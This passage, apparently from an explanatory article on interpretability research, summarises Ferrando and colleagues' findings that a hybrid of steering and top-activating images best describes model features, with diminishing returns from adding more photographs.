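Ferrando and colleagues' results with their hybrid also support combining methods. Using more photographs to write the descriptions helped less and less beyond about 15,000 images, while adding steering brought an immediate improvement. When the researchers chose the best description of each feature by majority vote across their four measures, the hybrid won most often, followed by steering and top-activating images, which won about equally often.
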